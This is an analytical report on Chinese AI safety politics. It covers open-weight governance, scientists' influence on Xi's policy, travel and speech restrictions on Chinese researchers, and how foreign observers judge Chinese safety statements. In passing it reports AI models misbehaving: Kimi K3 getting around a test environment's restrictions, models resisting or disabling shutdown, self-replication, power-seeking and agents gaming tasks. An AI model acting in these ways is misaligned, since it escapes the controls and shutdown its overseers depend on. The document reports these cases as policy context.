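*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the Chinese government wants both development and security and has not decided how to balance them. Some observers thought China had settled the question of open-weight models when Xi told WAIC that countries should encourage open source. But Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and he has treated development and security as conditions for each other since 2014.

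The Chinese government has strong reasons to support open models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) traces them largely to China's shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States. Publishing a model lets developers around the world improve it, lets Chinese chipmakers design chips for it, and wins users abroad. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to also accept Chinese technical standards.

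Open weights even serve *anquan* in the sense of security, because a ministry or army that has the weights can run the model offline on secret data, and no foreign company can cut off its access.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change officials' minds, because the best models need very expensive hardware and the authorities already monitor the Chinese internet closely. A major cyberattack using a Chinese model is a more plausible trigger, as is a demonstration that a model can help make a pathogen. Chinese officials may also expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, since leading Chinese open models are thought to be about six months behind. That would give Beijing time to stop a release. But in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British AI Security Institute test environment, so China cannot count on American models to reveal every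 danger first.

Chinese scholars have proposed a compromise. In May 2026 Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a scheme with three tiers to a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court:

1. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would file information with a regulator.
2. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
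3. Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed.

Huang Li, another scholar, would ban publishing the weights of any model that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons. This is close to the position Yoshua Bengio took in his argument with Fu Ying in Paris. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, the state-media commentary account, was explaining the idea of tiers to the public.

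The government has begun to consider limits as well. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restrictions on the most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* adds that regulators were considering limits on overseas access. New export controls followed in October, but Concordia AI judged that they were "not the end of open weight".

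Arcesati is unsure whether these plans come from worry about unsafe models or about losing technology to rivals. The details of any rule should help show which. A government worried about misuse or loss of control would want to restrict dangerous weights inside China too, while one worried about rivals could restrict only foreign access. The reported focus on overseas access suggests the second motive, though officials may have both.

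### The UN and American chip controls

Chinese scientists and officials have agreed since at least 2023 that the UN should have a central role, though Qing Yuan concedes that it has struggled to coordinate the many competing forums. China can also work through the World AI Cooperation Organization. At its launch, Xi promised that China would provide developing countries with 5,000 training places over five years and help 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026).

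These promises follow from the 2023 Initiative, which called for aid to developing countries to narrow the gap in AI. They do little about a model that escapes its developer. *Qiushi*'s website recommends building trust first on subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The scientists at IDAIS instead started with the most dangerous systems, because they feared there might not be time to build trust on other subjects first.

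Like China, other governments tend to put aid first. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, organisers asked governments, companies and other groups about their priorities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Some of the gap between Chinese scientists and officials may therefore reflect a general difference between scientists and governments.

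Computer scientists and policy specialists differ on American chip controls. Premier Li Qiang complained about chip shortages and limits on talent exchanges at WAIC in 2025, according to News Sniffer's *China calls for global AI cooperation*. Qing Yuan blames "individual countries" for repeated export controls and for forming exclusive clubs, and argues that the resulting mistrust blocks joint work on military AI and risk assessment. Fu Ying and Xiao Qian have made similar complaints. The IDAIS statements do not mention the controls, but Americans signed them too, so the omission is poor evidence of what Yao or Zhang Ya-Qin thinks about chips.

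Export controls could directly affect safety talks. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes critics who expect Beijing to use the talks mainly to object to the controls. Beijing can reply that the controls obstruct cooperation, since American restrictions already make technical work with BAAI legally uncertain.

### Why political order and fast adoption come first

*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that an essay by Chen Yixin, a security official, described six principal risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that he also warned of danger to institutions and ideology if hostile forces use AI. He singled out two American products, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber,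 as threats to China's critical computer systems.

Cowhig (2026), who translated the essay in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, explains the practical basis for the political worry: AI could produce persuasive, human-sounding messages so cheaply that someone could use them on an industrial scale against the Party's rule. Yao would probably count such messages as misuse, but he did not include the Party's hold on power among the three kinds of risk he named in July 2026.

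Chen also stressed growth, calling AI the main arena of global technological competition, with innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the baseline. The government's 2025 AI Plus plan aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public welfare and government. Leaders see AI as a source of growth and as protection against dependence on the United States. Xi said in July that China's core "smart economy" industries were already worth at least 1 trillion yuan, the 2017 plan's target for the core AI industry in 2030.

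Political control and fast adoption support each other. A leadership that trusts its controls on content has less to fear from deploying chatbots and agents widely. Arcesati describes firm human control as the Party's precondition for the whole programme. Official texts therefore usually present safety as a way for China to use more AI, whereas for the signatories of the superintelligence statement it can be a reason to stop.

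### Did scientists change official thinking?

Language about loss of control appeared first in scientists' statements, then in technical standards, and last in Xi's speeches:

- May 2019: Zeng's Beijing AI Principles call for research on the risks of superintelligence.
- May to October 2023: Chinese scientists sign statements on extinction and existential risk.
- November 2023: The government signs the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions problems of control.
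- February 2024: TC260 warns about deception and self-replication in a technical document.
- March 2024: Scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing call for red lines on self-copying, power-seeking and deception.
- September 2024: TC260's first framework includes a future AI that obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power.
- September 2025: The second framework makes preventing loss of control a principle.
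- January 2026: Xi raises loss of control at a Politburo study session on future technologies.
- July 2026: Xi mentions it in public at WAIC, in what Arcesati calls his first known reference to the risk from AI specifically.
- September 2026: The third framework describes models that have already resisted shutdown.
- November 2026: *Qiushi* publishes its warning about human survival.

The order of events is consistent with scientists having persuaded officials, and the scientists did have access to them. Before WAIC in 2025, Yao and Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. At the conference, Zheng Nanning, who had lectured to the Politburo that April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control. In January 2026, the People's Daily published a conversation with Zeng about superintelligence, and Xi raised loss of control with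 the Politburo the same month.

Scientists can raise an idea before it appears in official policy without having caused the policy. TC260's September 2024 scenario closely resembles the IDAIS red lines of March 2024, but this does not establish influence, because TC260 had already warned about self-replication that February. Both groups may have taken the idea from the same foreign research. Zheng's warning came three months after his lecture to the Politburo, and outsiders do not know whether he said anything similar there.

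Perhaps officials influenced the scientists instead, by permitting them to speak. That can help explain how far the scientists' warnings spread, because the Party decides what appears in the People's Daily. It also fits the lack of public support from prominent scientists when the foreign ministry rejected a slowdown. But it cannot explain where the warnings came from, since Zeng was writing about superintelligence years before any leader mentioned loss of control. The October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence is also harder to explain this way, because the signatories went well beyond anything officials had said.

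Foreign events are a simpler explanation for some of the timing. *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported that the hacking ability of leading models was making Beijing see the dangers "in a new light", and Chen's essay named two such models. Zhong wrote about the Hugging Face incident within days of OpenAI's disclosure. But that incident probably came too late to affect Xi's speech on 17 July, and certainly too late to affect his remarks in January.

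Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina forum that when Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. As the models approached the frontier, she says, the problem became more immediate, and a government that wanted to lead global governance had to show that it took other countries' worries seriously. This explains why Xi's speeches gave more attention to safety in 2026 better than any single accident does.

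The agreement may also be partly a matter of shared wording. Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's theory journal the day before Xi's speech used "human control" broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power. Xi's few words on the subject fit any of these meanings. This ambiguity hardly affects TC260's third framework, which describes models disabling their own shutdown scripts, or Qing Yuan's sentence about AI developing its own goals. Both refer to much the same danger as Yao does.

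The most likely account combines several of these explanations. Scientists probably helped supply the vocabulary, especially through standards bodies on which some of them serve, while more capable models at home and abroad gave leaders a reason to use it. If the scientists had been the main influence, officials might have adopted more of their remedies, such as audits and a halt to the most dangerous work. The gap is only modest evidence against the scientists' influence, because governments often accept a scientific warning but reject the most burdensome recommendations.

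## What Chinese scientists can and cannot say abroad

Published rules show what Chinese officials may do to a scientist who travels or speaks abroad. Press reports, mostly citing unnamed sources, show some of what officials actually do. Beyond that, outsiders can only infer from what scientists say and leave out, which is much weaker evidence.

### Written rules

Under China's Higher Education Law, the president of a public university works under the leadership of its Party committee. A professor at Tsinghua therefore depends on a Party-led institution for promotion, funding and permission to travel for work. The law contains no list of opinions that professors may not express to foreigners, so they have to judge for themselves what would cause trouble.

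The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, can cover scientific and technical matters, and people whose jobs involve secrets need approval to leave the country. The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts the export of "important data". Neither law is much of a problem for a scientist discussing a published paper. Someone who has found a dangerous flaw in an unreleased Chinese model is in a more difficult position, because officials could treat the test results as sensitive.

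China's law on overseas nongovernmental organisations, in force since 2017, affects who can pay for dialogue. A foreign nonprofit must register an office in China or file its temporary activities with the police, and Chinese organisations may not take money from one that has done neither. Exchanges between universities or scientific institutes come under separate rules, so Berkeley can hold a seminar with Tsinghua more easily than a foreign AI safety charity can fund staff at an independent group in Beijing.

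A State Council regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 added new grounds for stopping citizens from leaving China. Two of them could affect scientists, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026):

- **Conduct abroad.** If a citizen does something unlawful abroad that endangers national security and interests, officials can bar that person from leaving again for six months to three years after returning.
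- **Technology exports.** If a citizen breaks export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, the commerce ministry or another central body can impose an exit ban. The article sets no maximum length for this one.

Officials must normally explain a ban in writing, but they can keep it secret from the person if telling them might affect national security. HRIC points out that embassies and provincial governments would judge what a person did in another country. The regulation does not mention speech, but "national security and interests" is broad enough to make a cautious scientist hesitate. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that such terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

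Others read the regulation more narrowly. Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that the technology clause requires an actual violation, and that officials cannot bar people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. The state-run Global Times called the regulation a refinement of existing rules, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). It is too early to say who is right, since the Japanese company Timewell (2026) had found no implementing rules or reported uses of the technology clause by 6 November.

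The export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026 would extend that clause to more activities. They list 23 AI technologies, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that they exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases. A Chinese scientist could still present a published safety method in London, but explaining an unpublished training method at a closed workshop might count as an export, and a violation could lead to an exit ban. This would affect safety researchers more than most, because the details of how a company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests can also help a competitor.

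PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) noted that the proposal came while China and the United States were making progress on a channel for AI incidents. A useful warning about an escaped model may need technical detail, and the sender will want to know whether the export rules allow sharing it.

### Reports of travel restrictions

Since 2025 the press has described increasingly strict controls on travel by people in AI:

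- **February 2025.** The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. They feared leaks, and also that Washington might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as Taipei Times (2025) recounted. GZERO Media (2025) described these as warnings from local officials, with no official ban. People who did travel had to report their contacts afterwards, according to Asia Business Daily.
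- **May 2026.** Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed approval before going abroad. Some engineers had previously only had to report their plans. The article, carried in The Edge Singapore's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*, also mentions that China had restricted travel by prominent university researchers for years.
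- **September 2026.** Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval too, even for short trips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk relayed Bloomberg's caution that this was not a blanket ban and might not apply to every restricted person's family.

The reports are consistent with each other, but they come mainly from two news organisations citing unnamed people, and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions in May. Nobody has published an order that sets out who needs approval. In a more specific case, the Financial Times reported that authorities had stopped two co-founders of the AI company Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta.

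Officials seem to restrict travel more than the published rules do. The May restrictions came before the new exit regulation, and Bloomberg's sources said that officials chose people for their importance to the country. Choosing people this way is hard to reconcile with Song and Guan's view that an occupation alone is not a reason to stop someone leaving. Officials may be using another rule or putting pressure on employers.

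The newest restrictions target people who build models, and many other Chinese participants still travel. Fu Ying attended the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, and Concordia AI's staff visited OpenAI in October. Foreigners may therefore find it easier to meet a governance scholar than a DeepSeek engineer, and may hear more about principles than about which safeguards failed. They can still meet company staff in China, for example at WAIC, if their own governments and employers let them go.

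### Xue Lan on Capitol Hill and in the People's Daily

On 30 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public panel on Capitol Hill about existential risks from AI. The speakers were Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Xue's institute published his exchanges with Sanders in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Three months later Xue gave a long interview to the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. Pekingnology translated the interview.

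| | In both | Only on Capitol Hill | Only in the People's Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | AI is uncertain and changes faster than governments can respond | A few countries and companies could hold all the most powerful tools | Misuse, loss of control and disruption across society; AI that improves itself without human engineers; people handing their thinking over to machines |
| Remedies | Update rules quickly; help developing countries use AI | Joint US–China safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols; heavy punishment only for clear dangers | Keep ultimate human control; use the UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization |
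| Criticisms | Governance lags behind the technology | International efforts are fragmented; the story of a US–China race is inaccurate; China's system has "weaknesses and problems" | There is little reason to expect more from the United States; AI companies should not decide where society goes |

Xue was more explicit about the dangers of AI in the Party's newspaper than in front of the Americans. He told the People's Daily that loss of control was the most concerning kind of risk, and that people must avoid a stage where AI keeps improving itself without them. His published answers to Sanders mention neither point, although the panel was about existential risk.

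The questions explain much of this. Sanders asked Xue about international cooperation, Chinese regulation and geopolitical rivalry, and three other speakers could describe the danger. Xi had also spoken at WAIC about loss of control shortly before the newspaper interview, which probably made the subject easier to raise in China.

Xue was more careful about a pause. He told the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time for one. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he talked about self-improving AI and did not answer directly. By Zeng's account, Xue had backed a related idea, the call to prohibit superintelligence, nine months earlier.

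His criticisms also changed with the audience. He told only the Americans that China's system had weaknesses, without naming them. He did not complain to them about chip controls, even when Sanders invited him to discuss the rivalry. In the People's Daily he praised Xi's "vision and foresight" and the Party's ability to adapt, and did not criticize Chinese policy. The interviewer had brought Xi and the Party into the questions, which made it hard to answer differently.

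Some of this is ordinary politeness to a host, and an American professor might be just as tactful in Beijing. Xue's two accounts of what governments should do are also compatible. The senator's audience heard Xue's real proposals but learned less about his fears than readers of the People's Daily did.

### Warnings and disagreements in public

Chinese scientists can warn of catastrophe at home as well as abroad. At a conference in Shanghai, Andrew Yao spoke of humanity being "eliminated". Sheehan and Singer found that concern about loss of control was growing in official standards work by 2025. Scientists who raise that risk today are saying something Xi has also said.

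Many of these warnings never reach foreigners. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, including speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and never promoted in English. It covers Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978. In 2022 he told the CAC's internet conference in Wuzhen that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks already behave in ways their makers cannot control. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI safeguards, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

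Huang Tiejun of BAAI signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked developers to pause work for six months on models more powerful than GPT-4. In 2025 he argued for speeding up defences instead of slowing AI down, comparing this to building a stronger shield rather than blunting the spear. He did not renounce his earlier support for a pause.

The scientists also contradict one another. Huang has predicted AGI around 2045, while Yao said in 2025 that it was arriving faster than anticipated. Zhang Bo argues that a truly intelligent machine needs some freedom and cannot completely obey human control, which is hard to reconcile with the science ministry committee's demand that AI stay under human control at all times. Legal scholars have publicly debated whether China should pass a comprehensive AI law.

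Logogram suggests that Chinese experts have considerable freedom on issues where the leadership has not settled on a policy, and that they generally avoid contradicting the policies it has settled on. The debates over the AI law and open-weight models fit this well, since scholars argued about both while officials were undecided. The idea of a slowdown may fit too. Xue was able to mention a pause in July, but no prominent Chinese scientist is known to have publicly defended a slowdown after the foreign ministry rejected one in September. However, a single case is weak evidence that the ministry silenced anyone.

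### Subjects that rarely come up

When Chinese scientists talk to foreigners about AI risk, they rarely discuss military AI, surveillance, the failings of particular Chinese laboratories, or the Party's policies. The reason is probably different for each subject.

The choice of forum explains most of the silence on military AI. Computer scientists at IDAIS concentrate on other dangers, while CISS has discussed weapons and nuclear command with Brookings since 2019. Even in those talks, the Chinese side has said little about what its own military is doing. The most likely reason is secrecy, and retired officers from any country would be careful about this subject.

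Naming Chinese laboratories is evidently allowed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published poor scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Concordia AI's 2026 newsletters cover how DeepSeek tries to stop its agents from gaming their tasks and how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Chinese professors much more rarely tell foreigners that a particular company is reckless. Many work with these companies or train students for them, so they have personal reasons to be tactful even without political pressure.

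It is harder to tell why Chinese scientists don't discuss **surveillance** at these meetings. Participants in a meeting about biological weapons or escaped models have little reason to bring up police cameras, so the topic of the meeting may fully explain the silence. But a Chinese scientist who did want to raise the subject would have to criticise the security agencies in front of foreigners, which would be far riskier than criticising a chatbot.

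The evidence that Chinese scientists hold back their views is strongest on Party policy. Chinese experts do criticise the government on smaller matters, as Xiao Qian did over the agenda for the American talks, but none of the prominent participants is known to have publicly criticised Xi or the Party's control over AI. They disagree about so much else that they are unlikely to all agree on this, so some are probably keeping quiet.

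### Restrictions from other countries

Foreign governments also limit these conversations. BAAI is on the US Entity List, which does not forbid talking to its scientists or sharing published research, but a university lawyer may still advise against a joint project. At WAIC in 2026, Asia Society found that export controls and blacklisting had overtaken tariffs as the main grievance in China's AI industry.

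American rules can also keep Chinese scientists from examining the models under discussion. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using some of Anthropic's strongest models, including Mythos 5, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). Such a ban also applies to foreigners from friendly countries. Americans, by contrast, can download many of the best Chinese models and test them without asking permission.

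Visas are another obstacle. In 2020 President Trump barred entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the US government believed were helping China's military. The ban matters for laboratories such as Peng Cheng, which works with a Chinese military university. Joint research faces narrower limits. Since 2011, for example, Congress has restricted NASA's direct cooperation with China, but those restrictions concern space, not AI safety.

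A Chinese scientist invited to speak abroad may need permission from a university or ministry at home and a visa from the host country. When an invited speaker fails to appear, the organisers may not know which government was responsible, or whether the speaker was busy.

### How American scientists' limits differ

American scientists also face limits on what they can say. AI companies make their staff sign confidentiality agreements, and in 2024 OpenAI had to drop terms that discouraged former employees from criticising it. US government scientists with security clearances must report foreign contacts and private foreign travel, and usually need official review before publishing about their work. American export law can treat a technical conversation with a foreigner as an export, much as the Chinese proposal might, and it also exempts published research.

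The main difference between Chinese and American companies is who limits what scientists can do and whether the scientists can escape those limits by leaving. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He still had to keep Google's secrets, but he could criticise the company, the industry and the American government. A scientist who leaves DeepSeek may still need the state's approval to travel, because officials reportedly decide whose travel to restrict based on their importance to the country as well as their employer.

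American limits on speech mostly concern information, whereas Chinese scientists must also consider whether their opinions are acceptable. An American official with a clearance cannot reveal a classified test, but can usually resign and call the president's AI policy foolish. In the United States, someone who thinks the government has gone too far can go to an independent court or to newspapers the government does not control. In China, the Party controls the courts and the main newspapers, and officials can ban people from leaving the country without telling them, so that they find out only at the airport.

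## How outside observers interpret Chinese safety statements

Foreign observers can draw opposite conclusions from the same remarks by Chinese scientists. After Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke on the Capitol Hill panel in April 2026, MIRI included their remarks in its memo of promising signals from China. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) described the two men as "touting China's contributions" and treated their appearance as part of a diplomatic campaign. Observers disagree about why the scientists spoke and whether anyone in Beijing listens to them.

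Most observers take one of four views, though some combine them or have moved from one to another.

### Sincere and gaining influence

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argue that Chinese concern about AI safety is real and rising. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation published as Trump arrived in Beijing in May 2026, Sheehan said that safety had "risen much higher on the agenda". He pointed to the growing attention to misuse and loss of control in TC260's framework, and to Zhou Bowen's new standards group.

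In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) compared 2026 with the failed Geneva talks of 2024. In Geneva the Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Since then the Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark of Anthropic found its results similar to his company's. Singer concluded that both sides now took these risks seriously.

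MIRI's memo adds breadth by quoting Xi, the premier, a vice premier, an ambassador and several scientists. But it collects only favourable statements and leaves out setbacks, such as the government dropping the AI law from its 2025 agenda. It quotes Xue complaining on Capitol Hill that international agreements are fragmented, but someone with no fear of superintelligence could make the same complaint.

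The weakness of this view is that it relies mostly on statements and on the work of one laboratory that cannot speak for the government. Sheehan acknowledged that Chinese leaders "haven't made up their mind" about AI safety, and that Chinese companies' tests for frontier risks are "nowhere near the level" of American ones. He thinks Chinese companies have so many compulsory checks to pass that they do little voluntary testing, which would make the lack of testing less damning but would not reduce the danger.

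### Sincere but marginal

The AI Frontiers article on CnAISDA makes the best case that the worried scientists are sincere but have little power. It accepts that technical concerns can be shared across borders, but concludes that China ranks frontier safety below AI development and economic growth, both at home and in its diplomacy. It cites CnAISDA's lack of staff and money, and DeepSeek's absence from the second round of company safety commitments in July 2025 after it had signed the first.

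Logogram questions the quality of the warnings themselves. It found several senior Chinese scientists' comments broadly reasonable but "somewhat fuzzy" in the details, as if the scientists had never had to defend them in a hard argument. Officials can ignore a vague warning more easily than a detailed proposal.

This view differs from Sheehan's on influence but hardly at all on sincerity. Singer has taken positions close to both. His 2025 paper on CnAISDA was cautious about the state's motives, and a year later he wrote that a lot had changed.

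Much of the evidence for marginality dates from 2025, before Xi raised loss of control with the Politburo. By 1 December 2026, Thorbecke (2026) was arguing in a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. Advisers whose memos stay secret may also look marginal to foreigners until a decision goes their way.

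### A tool of the state

More suspicious observers think China talks about safety to gain time, standing or technology. McGuire gives the fullest version of this view in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, arguing that Beijing sees safety dialogues as a way to obtain the technology it needs to catch up. He is at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council.

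McGuire relies on the Geneva talks, where he says Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls, and on China's long refusal to accept substantive arms control. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. McGuire adds that China has never experienced anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nuclear talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced nothing of substance before that crisis, but within nine months after it, they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

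Fellows at the Center for European Policy Analysis, another Washington think tank, were also pessimistic in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a set of short comments from before Xi's September visit. James Lewis writes that Xi wants to reassert China's standing as an equal of the United States and win concessions while giving up little. Kevin Allison thinks Beijing's overriding concern is protecting the Party, and he expected at most a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks.

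Wong and Fedasiuk emphasize markets, arguing that if developing countries adopt Chinese rules for AI, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell there and American companies will find it harder.

Some of these forecasts can now be checked. Allison's was accurate, because the two governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel days later. But Sheehan, who takes Chinese concern much more seriously, had also expected very little, so the result does not favour either of them. McGuire thought nuclear weapons were probably the only military field in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. If China confirmed the wider military agreement that Bessent reported in November, it would be evidence against McGuire's view.

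This view explains statements made to foreigners better than statements foreigners were unlikely to read, since a speech to an all-Chinese audience will not loosen American chip controls. It is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can treat Chinese agreement as a tactic and Chinese refusal as bad faith.

### Control and speed

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026), of the American Special Competitive Studies Project, thinks many Americans are asking the wrong question. In her account, Americans argue about safety and speed, meaning how fast models should improve compared with people's ability to test and secure them. The main Chinese argument, she says, is about control and speed, meaning how fast AI can spread without weakening the Party's command of information, data and social order.

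Speed here means adopting AI more than inventing it. The government's AI Plus plan aims for new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Lee says the planning and industry ministries favour speed, while the state security ministry and the CAC favour control. Chen Yixin's essay on AI risks fits this account. As state security minister, he wanted more Party control so that adoption could continue, and had no reason to ask for a slowdown. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control".

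*The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a report in The Straits Times by the New York Times journalist Lily Kuo, helps explain the confidence behind this approach. Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. People who trust the state to do that will worry less about an AI escaping. But these measures would not help with an open-weight model that people abroad had already downloaded.

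In a November 2026 article for the Financial Times, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America rejects the claim that China cares only about protecting the Party. She describes taxi drivers in Wuhan whose protests against Baidu's driverless cars caught the leadership's attention. Chinese companies told her that summer that they were worried about new rules on companion chatbots, and some had removed their AI agents from app stores. Neither censorship nor fear of extinction, the usual foreign explanations, explains those rules well, although Sacks adds that the Party answers public complaints partly to stay in power.

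Lee's contrast is probably too sharp. She concedes that the two Chinese camps overlap, since the CAC also supervises the committee that writes the country's AI safety framework. Her description of the American debate fits specialists better than the public. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House director for China, told ChinaTalk that Americans' worries about AI had come more from deepfakes and effects on children than from biological weapons.

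Chinese priorities may also be changing. In Sheehan's view, Beijing has handled the internet and now AI in a sequence he calls "control, harness, govern". The government first secures political control, then spreads the technology through the economy, then deals with its wider harms. By his dating, the control phase for AI lasted from 2021 to 2023, and the govern phase was just beginning in 2026. If he is right, what Lee describes may be temporary.

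### Four tests

Observers have four main ways to judge a safety statement:

- **Does the speaker say the same thing in Chinese at home?** A warning that appears only in English may be for show. This test has lost some of its value since Xi began to mention loss of control, because repeating the phrase in Chinese can now express loyalty as well as worry. Warnings from before 2026 are better evidence.
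- **Does the statement cost the speaker anything?** Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, reasons this way about global warming. He believes China's leaders take it seriously because they are trying to move away from coal, which China has in abundance. A government that cared only about energy security would have kept burning it.
- **Does conduct follow?** AI Frontiers treats action as the truest test of CnAISDA's influence.
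- **Is the speaker near a decision?** This is a test of influence and reveals nothing about sincerity.

The table applies them to three statements.

| Test | Andrew Yao's support for a ban on superintelligence | The safety commitments of 17 Chinese companies | Xi's call to forestall loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same at home? | He gives the warning in Shanghai too; whether he argues for a ban there is less clear | Yes; they made the promises to a Chinese industry alliance | Yes; he raised it with the Politburo |
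| Costly? | Somewhat, because it goes beyond official policy | Barely; there is no known penalty for breaking them | Barely; it sets no limit on development |
| Conduct? | Mixed; he helped build CnAISDA and also trains AI developers | Little public evidence of compliance | Some new standards and guidelines, but no slowdown |
| Near a decision? | He can reach senior leaders but decides nothing | Yes, about their own models | Yes |

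Yao ranks highest for sincerity but lowest for power, while Xi has power but has given up little so far. The companies are the hardest to judge. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined their conduct and found that ten of the 17 companies had contributed to a national standard that requires developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values".

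China Media Project then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's recommended some and gave similar praise. These results show that the companies enforce political censorship, which few people on any side of the argument deny. But a company can test for both political content and catastrophic risks, so censorship is not evidence that these companies ignore the risks. The results support Lee's point about *anquan* better than they support the charge that the promises were empty.

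Zhipu is a more direct test. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, backed the same ban as Yao, and people from the company signed the IDAIS red line against unaided self-improvement. In November 2026 jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". The plan does not clearly break either promise, since people might still approve each step and the model might be far from superintelligent. But it is a reason to be less confident that Zhang's signature will affect what his company builds.

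### How much a signature should change a reader's mind

A small calculation shows why signatures are weak evidence. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose someone invites 100 Chinese experts to sign a warning about AI. Forty of them sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the other 60 would say so only because it helps them or the state. Signing carries little risk and brings foreign contacts, so most people in both groups sign. Later, a few signatories do something riskier, such as publishing embarrassing test results for a powerful company's model, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory did.

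| | Sincere | Instrumental | Share who are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone invited | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Those who sign | 36 | 45 | 44% |
| Signatories who also do something costly | 12 | 3 | 80% |
| Signatories who do nothing more | 24 | 42 | 36% |

A reader who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an expert is sincere should raise that estimate to 44 per cent after learning only that the expert signed a safety statement, but to 80 per cent after learning of an act that required a personal sacrifice.

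The general rule is to multiply the odds that an expert is sincere by how much more likely a sincere person is than an instrumental one to do what the expert did. Ninety per cent of sincere experts sign, compared with 75 per cent of instrumental ones. The ratio is 1.2, so signing raises the odds from 40:60, or about 0.67, to 0.8. Among signatories, one in three sincere experts takes the costly step, compared with one in 15 instrumental ones. The ratio is 5, so taking that step raises the odds from 0.8 to 4, which is a probability of 80 per cent.

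In this example, 36 per cent of signatories who do nothing more are sincere, because most sincere people never do anything that requires personal sacrifice either. A Chinese scientist's silence is therefore weak evidence of insincerity, especially when speaking up could end their career.

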